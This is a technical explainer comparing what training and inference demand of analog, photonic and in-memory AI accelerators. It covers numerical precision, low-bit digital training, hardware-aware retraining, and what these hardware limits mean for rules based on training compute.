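# Training and inference on analog, photonic and in-memory AI hardware, and what the difference means for compute rules

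## What training asks of a chip that running a model does not

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nearly all accelerators in use are digital, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs). They store numbers as bits in memory, move them to arithmetic units and move the results back. A newer family of chips avoids much of this movement, mainly to save energy. Some store a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, as electrical conductances and use currents to multiply. Others multiply with light, and others place small digital circuits inside the memory. Moving data between a processor and its memory chips takes roughly 10 to 100 times the energy of the logic operation itself, according to *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory*, a survey by Khan, de Lima and colleagues (2024).

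Most of these chips can run a network with fixed weights (*inference*) but cannot adjust the weights to reduce the network's error (*training*), which is normally done by gradient descent. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which GPUs train the weights and engineers then program them into the analog chip. The distinction matters for regulation because some AI rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation.

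### One layer, one training step

A layer of a neural network takes a vector of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $f$:

$$z = Wx, \qquad y = f(z).$$

The output $y$ is the next layer's input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, most of the weights are in matrices like this one, and the chip applies them in order during inference. Once the chip has $y$, it can discard $x$, though a transformer keeps keys and values for later tokens (words or fragments of words).

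Training begins with the same computation, the *forward pass*, but the machine has to store every layer's $x$. A loss function then scores the network's output against the right answer, and the *backward pass* computes how much each intermediate number contributed to the error. If $\delta$ is the sensitivity of the loss to a layer's $z$, then the sensitivity to its $x$ is $W^{\top}\delta$, the transposed matrix times the error vector. Multiplying that by the slope of the nonlinear function in the layer below gives that layer's $\delta$, and the process repeats down to the input.

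The weights need a gradient as well, and this is where the stored $x$ comes back in:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j.$$

This is an outer product, which combines two vectors into a matrix as large as $W$. The last stage, the *update*, moves each weight a small distance against its gradient, $W_{ij} \leftarrow W_{ij} - \eta\,\delta_i x_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, the machine first averages the gradient over a batch of many tokens.

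A toy case with four weights makes the sizes visible. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \eta = 0.01.$$

The forward product is $(4, 10)$, the backward product is $(-2.5, -3)$, and the new weights are 0.99, 1.995, 3.02 and 4.01. Every weight changed, by at most 0.02. Training a real model repeats such tiny writes over billions of weights.

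Training also needs a lot of memory besides the weights. The stored inputs grow with the number of layers and the number of tokens in the batch. Optimizer state takes up memory too. Adam, a standard method for choosing the size of each update, keeps two running averages for every weight. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) didn't have enough memory for this in their models above a billion parameters, so they trained those with Adafactor, an optimizer that stores less.

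### Counting the operations

This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a transformer with $N$ parameters, Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. They put the backward pass at twice that, which brings training to about $6N$ per token. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, explains that the backward pass takes twice as many because it computes gradients with respect to both the inputs and the weights. Training therefore uses three products, $Wx$, $W^{\top}\delta$ and $\delta x^{\top}$, at about $2N$ FLOPs each, while inference uses only $Wx$.

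Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Running it takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, so it would have to process 30 trillion tokens for its users before inference used as much compute as training.

The biggest omission from these approximate counts is attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues give its forward compute as $2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ per token, where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the length of the context and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the network. For a standard transformer shape, this equals $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$ times the $2N$ count. At a width of 8,192 and the 1,024-token contexts of their experiments, the fraction is about 1%.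 At 131,072 tokens it is 133%, so attention takes more compute than all the weight matrices combined. *CWM* has a matching term for training, three times as large. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds $2\,n_{\text{vocab}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ for turning the final vector into a choice among the words of the vocabulary. The short formulas also leave out biases, normalisation and the nonlinear functions. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, $N$ must count only the weights each token uses.

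The formulas also barely count the writing of new weight values, an omission that matters more for unconventional hardware. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, one step covered 524,288 tokens and the run lasted 250,000 steps. Each weight therefore took part in about three million counted operations per step and received one new value. On a GPU, that one write is negligible. On a chip that stores the weight as the physical state of a material, each of the 250,000 writes is a separate event that takes time and energy and wears the material.

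### Multiplying with currents

A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The device's conductance $G_{ij}$ stands for a weight. A voltage $V_i$ on row $i$ drives a current $G_{ij}V_i$ through the device (Ohm's law), and the currents that flow into the same column add up (Kirchhoff's current law):

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i.$$

The column currents are the matrix-vector product. All the multiplications happen at the same time, so the computation time does not grow with the size of the matrix, as long as the matrix fits in the array. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers use at least two devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

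In principle, the grid can also do the rest of a training step. Voltages on the columns produce currents on the rows, which gives the product with the transposed matrix. Overlapping pulses on rows and columns change each device roughly in proportion to $\delta_i x_j$, which computes the outer product and applies the update in one step. In their tutorial, Le Gallo and colleagues say a crossbar can do both of these operations, as well as the forward product, in constant time. In practice, the obstacle is mostly the devices, which respond unevenly to upward and downward pulses and survive a limited number of them.

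At the edges of the array, a digital-to-analog converter (DAC), or a driver that varies the length of a voltage pulse, turns each input number into a signal, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each output current back into a number. An inference chip can put the input circuits on one side and the ADCs on the other. To also read the transpose for training, a chip needs both kinds of circuit on both sides, or switches that swap their connections.

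*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's Hermes chip, which has 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 weights, 4,194,304 in all, on a square 12 millimetres across. Each weight uses four devices, and each row of a crossbar has its own ADC. Small digital units correct the ADC readings, apply the nonlinear functions and pass 8-bit results to other crossbars. The weights stay in place and only the vectors move, an arrangement called weight-stationary. To load a weight, the chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance, compares it with the target and repeats the process if they differ. That is tolerable when it happens once per model, but training would require new values at every step.

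No one disputes that the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) reduce the savings. Vishal Sarin, chief executive of Sagence, a start-up whose chips use flash memory, told Semiconductor Engineering that without ADCs the company's design would draw three to four orders of magnitude less current per operation than conventional designs, and that precise ADCs reduce that advantage by one order of magnitude. These are the company's own figures.

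### Multiplying with light

Photonic chips use interference to compute the same product. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer takes in two beams, mixes them, delays one relative to the other and mixes them again. The delay determines whether the waves reinforce or cancel at each output, so the device acts on the pair of beams as an adjustable 2 by 2 matrix. A mesh of $N(N-1)/2$ such devices can perform any $N \times N$ unitary matrix, meaning one that redistributes light without losing any, as *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* (2023) explains. An ordinary weight matrix is not unitary, but singular value decomposition splits it into two unitary matrices with a simple rescaling between them, $M = U\Sigma V^{*}$. Two meshes can perform the unitary matrices, and a row of attenuators between them can do the rescaling.

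Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, used a photonic chip to run a two-layer network that distinguished four spoken vowels. They trained the network by backpropagation on a conventional computer, converted its weight matrices into 48 phase settings for the chip, and left the nonlinear function to electronics. The chip classified 138 of 180 test cases correctly (76.7%), compared with 165 (91.7%) in a simulation. They attributed the gap mainly to imprecise phases and noise in the light detectors. Converting matrices into phases is also awkward for training. A small change to a weight matrix $W$ can shift many phases at once, so training must either recompute the phases after every update or adjust them directly.

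Size is a harder limit for photonics than for electronics. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) models an $N \times N$ mesh in which the share of light that gets from an input to an output is $\alpha^{N+1}/N$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction that one splitter transmits. With $N = 100$ and a loss of 0.23 decibels per splitter, the paper's figure for heater-tuned devices, about one part in 20,000 arrives. The paper estimates that two rival designs, which weight the light with tiny rings or absorbing patches, can reach a maximum size of about 100 by 100. The signal also passes through more stages than in an electronic crossbar: DAC, modulator, optical circuit, photodetector, amplifier and ADC. The paper lists a processor from the company Lightmatter at 0.81 trillion operations per second per watt, compared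 with 9.76 for Hermes. The Lightmatter processor uses light only to broadcast the inputs and does the weighting and adding in electronics.

### Digital chips with arithmetic in the memory

In-memory computing can also be digital. *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (Yoshioka, Ando and colleagues, 2024) describes circuits in which logic gates beside each memory cell multiply bits and a tree of adders sums them. These circuits don't measure currents, so they need no converters and have no analog noise, and some can handle the floating-point numbers common in training. Their drawbacks are area and power use. Naveen Verma told Semiconductor Engineering that adders inside the memory use the same energy as adders outside it and merely make the memory bigger. Verma has an interest in the comparison because his company, EnCharge, sells the analog alternative, but Yoshioka and colleagues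 also find digital in-memory circuits less efficient than analog ones at medium precision.

What a chip can do depends heavily on its type of memory. The table lists the main candidates, with Khan and colleagues' write figures where available.

| Memory | What holds the weight | Without power | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | The mix of crystalline and glassy material in a small volume | Stays, but drifts | About 50 ns, 100 pJ per bit |
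| Resistive (RRAM) | A conducting filament through an oxide | Stays | Over 10 ns, 0.1–1 pJ per bit |
| Flash | Charge inside a transistor | Stays | Erasure by the block, then slow programming |
| SRAM | A loop of transistors, one bit per cell | Vanishes | 1–10 ns, 1–10 fJ per bit |
| Capacitor cell | Charge on a capacitor | Leaks away | Fresh charge before the old leaks off |

EnCharge's design combines the last two, storing bits in SRAM cells and adding with capacitors above them. Magnetic memory (MRAM) is also a candidate and lasts well, but its two states differ in resistance only by a factor of two or three, according to *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026), which leaves little room for intermediate values. The same study finds that resistive memory uses less energy than phase-change memory but varies more from device to device. Phase-change cells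 are still improving. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) reports a cell whose precision approaches 6 bits.

Writing a bit to phase-change memory takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as writing one to SRAM. That hardly matters for inference, where the chip writes its weights once and reads them indefinitely, so the memory mainly needs to retain them. Training rewrites the weights repeatedly, which makes write energy more important than retention. Khan and colleagues conclude that phase-change and resistive memory suit training poorly but could beat other technologies at inference by orders of magnitude. SRAM is easy to rewrite but bulky, so *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022) considers it poorly suited to holding large weight matrices.

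### The argument for compute rules

If the hardware divides in this way, an argument about regulation suggests itself. Training would stay on large digital clusters, which governments can find and oversee, however widely the chips for running models spread. Laid out in steps:

1. Analog, photonic and in-memory hardware will run frontier models well enough to spread.
2. It cannot train them.
3. That limit will last.
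4. Inference hardware adds little to training.
5. So rules that count training compute on digital clusters keep their hold on frontier development.

The claim that this hardware will spread does less to support the argument than to show why it matters, since the chips would pose no problem for the rules if they never ran a frontier model. The main reason to doubt that they will has been storage capacity. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) puts a current frontier model at about a trillion parameters, which would take about 34 square metres of chips at the density of Hermes. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a flash-based prototype from IBM and Micron that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, which would reduce the area to about 0.2 square metres. That density is somewhat optimistic, because it counts only the circuit area that Narayanan and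 colleagues consider necessary. The prototype was also tested only on a small model, an image classifier with 11 million weights, which lost 0.43 percentage points of accuracy on an easy set of pictures and 3.23 on a harder one. Storage is therefore much less of a barrier than it was, but running a frontier model on such a chip remains a projection.

Chips described as unable to train are limited to different degrees. *Physical Foundation Models* proposes analog processors that each run a single model and cannot be reprogrammed, and these could not train anything. Phase-change and resistive chips can change their weights, but inefficiently and imprecisely. The memory cells in an SRAM chip with digital arithmetic don't have these limits. If such a chip cannot train, its designers left out the storage, number formats or links between chips that training needs, and a later design could add them.

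The limit may not last, because researchers are working to overcome it. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, keep a language model's original weights fixed on analog arrays and train only small added matrices, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They write that even this partial training has to cope with errors in the forward products, the backward products and the physical updates. Inference has to cope only with errors in the forward products.

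Inference hardware could contribute to training by running the forward pass, which it does well and which makes up a third of ordinary training compute. This is difficult in pre-training, because the weights change after every batch and a weight-stationary chip would have to reload them each time. Reloading is less of an obstacle for training methods that do more computation between updates.

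## Numerical precision in training and in inference

Analog and photonic chips compute less precisely than digital ones, which only partly explains why they run models but rarely train them. Many of the multiplications in digital training now use 4-bit numbers, so low-precision arithmetic does not in itself rule out training. However, training has so far also needed a higher-precision copy of the weights, in which many small updates can add up.

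### What "8-bit" can mean

An "8-bit" chip may store 8 bits per weight, use 8-bit converters or deliver results accurate to 8 bits. Bits per weight determine how many values each weight can take, which is 16 for 4 bits and 256 for 8. Converter bits determine how finely a DAC resolves the inputs and an ADC resolves the outputs. Weight bits and converter bits differ because each output is a sum of many products. With 256 rows, 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, an exact column sum can take 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 bits, and an 8-bit ADC keeps roughly the top 8.

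Noise reduces accuracy further. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the correct signal divided by the power of the error. Engineers often convert it into an effective number of bits,

$$b_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} - 1.76}{6.02}.$$

By this formula, a chip with 8-bit converters and an output SNR of 32 decibels delivers about 5 bits.

Dynamic range, which is distinct from precision, is the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero numbers that a system can represent. Floating-point formats get a wide range by storing a number's scale (the exponent) separately from its digits (the mantissa).

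| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Step just above 1 | Smallest above zero | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 and 7 | 0.0078 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 0.00098 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, hardware gives each small block of numbers a shared scale. In MXFP4, an open standard, each block has 32 numbers and its scale is a power of two. NVFP4, which the chip maker NVIDIA describes in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), uses blocks of 16 with a more precise 8-bit scale, plus one FP32 scale for the whole matrix.

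Inference tolerates low-precision numbers partly because random errors in thousands of products partially cancel when the chip adds them. A language model's final step is to choose among words, and a small error seldom changes which word ranks highest. Errors during inference also don't change the weights. Semiconductor Engineering reports that inference hardware may cut weights to four or five bits, sometimes fewer, but that the model has to be prepared for it. A group at IBM found that even 9-bit ADCs introduced errors in models trained with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but that models trained at lower precision matched the floating-point results with 7-bit ADCs.

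The backward pass needs more dynamic range, because gradients vary enormously in size and many are tiny. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that gradients also tend to shrink as training goes on, while the noise from 4-bit rounding stays about constant, and uses this to explain why 4-bit training becomes less effective late in a run. An analog array has a fixed maximum voltage, so entries a thousand times smaller than the largest one are lost in the noise. A digital circuit can rescale the whole vector before it enters the array, but this doesn't help small entries in the same vector as large ones.

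### Small updates in a coarse memory

Training needs enough numerical resolution to preserve small weight updates. Suppose a weight equals 1 and training adds 0.001 to it 1,000 times. In BF16, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-7}$, or about 1.0078, so rounding to the nearest number turns 1.001 back into 1 each time. After 1,000 updates the BF16 weight is still 1, while an FP32 copy has reached about 2.

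Analog devices can also lose small weight updates to rounding. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a device's number of states as its weight range divided by the smallest change a pulse can make. With 1,000 states between −1 and 1, that step is 0.002, and a controller that programs the nearest level would lose any update smaller than half a step, or 0.001. The device's step is the same across its whole range, whereas floating-point values are closer together near zero. Around 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so BF16 would record an update of 0.001 quite well.

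A thousand states per device, or about 10 bits, is also a generous assumption. Li and colleagues say that successful training needs at least 8 bits and that practical resistive memory provides about 4. In their simulation, LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, failed to converge with 4-bit devices. Electrochemical cells (ECRAM) can have thousands of states, but their materials are unstable and incompatible with standard chip manufacturing.

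Updates this small are normal in large models. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. The usual software applies updates to an FP32 copy of the weights, then rounds that copy to BF16 to generate outputs. The rounding hides any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 0.4–0.5% of the BF16 weights changed at each step, and the BF16 copy lagged the FP32 copy by 50 to 150 steps. In a small test on 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised the accuracy of an FP32 model from 17% to 84%, while the rounded model stayed at 19% for three updates. BF16 is therefore precise enough to run this model but not to record how it changes during training.

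The FP32 copy holds the *master weights*. It keeps every small update, so rounding only delayed the changes to the BF16 copy. If the BF16 copy had been the only one, most of the updates would have been lost. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified the rounding of weight updates as the bottleneck in training that uses only 16-bit numbers.

### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding avoids the systematic loss. If a number $a$ lies between two representable neighbours $a_l$ and $a_u$, the machine rounds it up with probability

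$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{a - a_l}{a_u - a_l}$$

and down otherwise, so the average result is exactly $a$. In the example, each update of 0.001 has a 12.8% chance of moving the BF16 weight by a full step of 0.0078. Over 1,000 updates that makes about 128 steps, which take the weight from 1 to 2 on average. *FAST* (2021) proves the general result for a constant gradient: stochastic rounding gives the same expected total change as no rounding at all.

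Stochastic rounding adds noise. Each rounding adds a variance of at most $u^2/4$, where $u$ is the spacing. After $n$ updates of size $\Delta$, the variance is $n\Delta(u-\Delta)$, which for small updates is roughly the distance travelled times the spacing. The BF16 weight therefore ends at 2, give or take 0.08. For a device with 1,000 states moving from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.03. With 16 states it is 0.35, about a third of the movement.

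Crossbar training already works much like this. The pulses on rows and columns are random, and a device changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide, so the average change equals the intended one. Li and colleagues prove that the variance of the error is proportional to the learning rate times the device's step size. In digital training, lowering the learning rate suppresses the noise from sampling data, because the variance of that noise falls with the square of the rate. Halving the learning rate only halves the variance of pulse noise per update, and the weight then needs twice as many updates to cover the same distance, so the total variance stays the same. In their analysis, an error proportional to the step size remains however long training lasts.

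BF16 has small enough steps for stochastic rounding to work well. In a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), BF16 weights with stochastic rounding came close to FP32 weights even at the smallest batch sizes. Gao and Gao used stochastic rounding to make their BF16 copy follow the master weights and gained an average of 6.1 percentage points over 25 matched pairs of runs. They also had to compute the training loss on the rounded copy, because training collapsed otherwise. Stochastic rounding does not fully substitute for resolution, as *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) finds that training can stagnate at small learning rates.

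### What another bit costs in analog

In a digital circuit, adding precision takes fairly little extra circuitry. An adder needs one more cell per bit. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 to 12 bits makes the multiplier a little over twice as large. In an analog circuit, each added bit doubles the number of levels within the same voltage range, so the noise has to halve.

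When thermal noise limits an analog-to-digital converter's precision, each extra bit requires halving the noise voltage. The noise voltage on a capacitor falls with the square root of its capacitance, so halving it takes four times the capacitance and about four times the energy. Converters with few bits are further from this limit, and their energy roughly doubles with each bit. The fastest type, for example, compares the signal with every level at once, so it needs 15 comparators for 4 bits and 255 for 8. Going from 8 to 12 bits therefore multiplies the energy of a conversion by between 16 and 256.

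Noise also limits precision in photonic hardware, because photons arrive at random. A detector that should count $N$ photons typically counts $N \pm \sqrt{N}$. The relative error is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many photons. An error of one part in $2^b$ requires about $2^{2b}$ photons, which is 65,536 for 8 bits and 4.3 billion for 16. At the telecom wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, the energy per output is about 8 femtojoules for 8 bits and 0.55 nanojoules for 16. Eight bits takes little energy by this measure, particularly as one output can combine hundreds of products, but the figures are minimums that ignore losses in the laser, the circuit and the detector.

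*Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks* (Huang, Sorger and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier work to estimate that digital computation uses less energy than analog above a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 10,000. If this is a ratio of powers, it equals 40 decibels, or a little over 6 effective bits. This rough estimate falls within the range of precision that inference needs.

Designers can exceed the precision of the analog hardware by splitting a number into slices, running each slice through the hardware separately and combining the results digitally. Each slice needs its own conversion between analog and digital. Slicing suits fixed weights, but Li and colleagues consider it much harder to extend to training, where the weights on every slice keep changing and the devices respond unevenly.

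Reported precision mostly lies between 4 and 9 bits. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that noise caps the accuracy of analog crossbars at 8 bits. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists weights made from microscopic rings that reached 4.1 bits plus a sign in 2017, 7 bits in 2020 and 9 bits in 2022. The 9-bit result relied on active control to correct for drift and for interference between channels. Optical phase-change weights range from 4 to 6 bits, and one weight based on an optical amplifier reached 11.6 bits.

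These photonic figures describe how precisely engineers can set a weight. The effective precision of a whole chip is probably lower, because errors in the inputs, detectors and converters add to errors in the weights.

### Digital training in 8 and 4 bits

FP8 training is already common on digital hardware, and several large models have been trained in FP4, which suggests that 4-bit numbers are not too coarse for training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The FP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%.

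NVIDIA used 4-bit inputs for all three matrix products of a training step in most linear layers, with stochastic rounding for the gradients. It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, and left the embeddings, output layer, normalisation and attention in BF16 or FP32. The master weights, accumulated weight gradients and optimizer's running averages stayed in FP32.

NVIDIA has since used the method at a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ estimate. The team again kept the last 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embeddings and some other parts. To measure the effect of 4-bit training on loss, it copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy in BF16 for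 another 74 billion tokens. The average gap in loss was below 0.4%. This is weaker evidence than a complete BF16 run would be, but nobody has published a larger comparison of this kind for FP4. For the slightly earlier *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching to 8 bits near the end of training. This improved the loss but not accuracy on tasks, so the final model used NVFP4 throughout training.

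One failure in training the Ultra model closely resembled the example with 1 and 0.001. To speed up communication, the team had begun accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Some of those gradients came from auxiliary parts of the model that were designed to contribute little, and BF16 rounding nearly erased these gradients. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32 accumulation, and training became stable again. A second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained, and switching everything to BF16 did not fix it.

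It is less settled how many layers need higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved on NVIDIA's 2025 method, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the same model finished 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training. They warn that short trials are misleading, since the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Yet *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model of a different design that trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting its first or last layers. Training still used FP32 for master weights, running averages and gradient accumulation. The overall speedup over BF16 was about 20%, although NVIDIA's GPUs multiply FP4 matrices at least four times as fast as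 BF16 ones.

*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker AMD, reports that when a master weight sits near a rounding boundary, tiny changes to it can flip its 4-bit version back and forth between two levels. Resetting such weights to the centre of their level reduced the extra training steps that MXFP4 needed from 20% to 5%. The final loss was 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 for BF16. The team simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and did not quantize the output layer or the gates that choose which experts handle a token.

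*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a single system that uses different numerical precision for training and inference. During post-training, the optimizer updates FP32 master weights. The software rounds the expert weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the forward and backward passes. When the model only generates outputs for reinforcement learning, it runs directly on the FP4 weights.

Some researchers are trying to do without the FP32 copy. Ding and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 64 billion tokens with BF16 master weights and an optimizer state of roughly 4 to 5 bits per value. Its loss was 0.838% higher than that of a BF16 run, but the most sensitive attention products stayed in BF16 and the FP4 arithmetic was simulated. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) removes master weights entirely and applies updates directly to FP8 weights. Its optimizer adds each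 rounding error to its momentum, a running average of past gradients, so that later steps recover the part of the update lost to rounding. This nearly matched training with master weights in models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. FP32 master weights may therefore be unnecessary at small scale, but no one has shown that a frontier model can train without them.

The digital results weaken the claim that analog multiplication is too coarse for training, since products of 4-bit numbers are good enough when the weights are stored elsewhere. But a GPU adds those products in FP32, so the only error is in the inputs. An analog column introduces noise into the sum, and an ADC then rounds the result. A column of 256 rows would also span 16 NVFP4 blocks, each with its own scale, but the wire adds all the currents together, so the chip would have to convert each block separately or use one scale for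 the whole column.

The results also do not suggest that a 4-bit array could hold the only copy of the weights. A hybrid machine could keep master weights in digital memory and use the array only to compute the products. But for a model of 550 billion parameters, FP32 master weights and Adam's two running averages occupy 6.6 terabytes, while the same model in NVFP4, ready for inference, would fit in about 0.31 terabytes.

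## Moving a digitally trained model onto analog hardware

Copying GPU-trained weights onto an analog chip works badly, because the chip stores each weight with a random error and its converters round and clip every input and output. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated this with ResNet-50, an image classifier with 26 million weights. Its error rate was 23.9% in floating-point arithmetic and 32.5% an hour after the transfer to simulated phase-change memory. Engineers can recover most of the lost accuracy by retraining the model on GPUs with a simulation of the chip's errors, programming the cells carefully, and then correcting for changes in the cells over time.

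### Retraining with simulated errors

Hardware-aware training alters the forward pass. The GPU adds random errors to the weights, rounds each layer's inputs as the chip's DACs would, and rounds and clips its outputs as the ADCs would. It computes the loss from the degraded result and uses it to update a clean copy of the weights. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, add noise of the form

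$$W^{\text{noisy}}_{ij} = W_{ij} + \gamma\,\max_j |W_{ij}|\;\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and the maximum runs over all the weights that feed output $i$. They got the best balance between accuracy and robustness with $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.03.

For small errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss under noise is approximately

$$L(W) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}^2}.$$

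The second term measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, so training that minimises the whole expression favours weights that can all be slightly wrong without raising the loss much. The errors need to be random for this to work. Büchel and colleagues found that models trained with 4-bit rounding, which produces the same error every time, adapt to that error and are less robust to analog noise. Rasch and colleagues also leave the defects of individual chips out of the training, so that one retrained model can run on many chips.

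Clipping deals with a different problem, outlier weights. The chip has to represent the largest weight by its largest conductance, $G_{\max}$, so all the weights that share a scale use $s = |W|_{\max}/G_{\max}$. A conductance error $\Delta G$ becomes a weight error $s\,\Delta G$. Suppose that nearly all the weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2, one equals 1, and the chip's typical error is 2% of its conductance range. The weights are then typically off by about 0.02. Clipping the outlier to 0.2 reduces this error to 0.004. The clipped weight is now far from its original value, but clipping happens after every training step, so the other weights can adjust.

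Measurements on IBM's Hermes chip show how much small weights suffer. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula fitted to them. If $w$ is a weight's size as a fraction of the largest in its column, the standard deviation of the programming error, as a fraction of that largest weight, is

$$\sigma(w) = \begin{cases}0.014 + 0.224w - 0.72w^2 + 0.952w^3 & w \le 0.292\\ 0.012 + 0.245w - 0.54w^2 + 0.40w^3 & w > 0.292.\end{cases}$$

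The error is about a tenth of the weight at $w = 0.5$ and nearly half at $w = 0.05$. Clipping moves small weights up this scale, where the relative error is smaller. Büchel and colleagues found that clipping improved the robustness of language models more than noise injection did, although the two worked best together.

Training with simulated converters lets the model adapt to fixed signal ranges. Digital hardware can recompute the range of a signal for every token, but an analog accelerator would lose much of its efficiency by doing so. Rasch and colleagues therefore tune each array's input range during retraining and then freeze it. The simulated converters also round signals, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so the backward pass skips the rounding step.

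### Programming the cells and correcting drift

Pulsing and re-reading each cell until it is close to its target removes most of the variation between devices. The formula above describes the programming noise that remains, which Büchel and colleagues call the dominant error on Hermes.

Engineers then calibrate the outputs by fitting a digital scale and offset to each one. This corrects consistent errors, such as a column that always reads 3% too high, but it cannot correct thousands of independent errors in the individual weights or noise that changes from one reading to the next. The model has to be retrained to tolerate those.

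Phase-change cells also lose conductance after programming. The usual model is a power law,

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, chosen here for illustration, conductance falls by 34% between one second and one hour after programming, and by a further 36% between one hour and one year. The standard correction is to measure the average decline and multiply the outputs by a gain that cancels it. Since $\nu$ differs between cells, the gain restores the average but leaves the weights slightly wrong relative to each other, and eventually the chip has to reprogram them.

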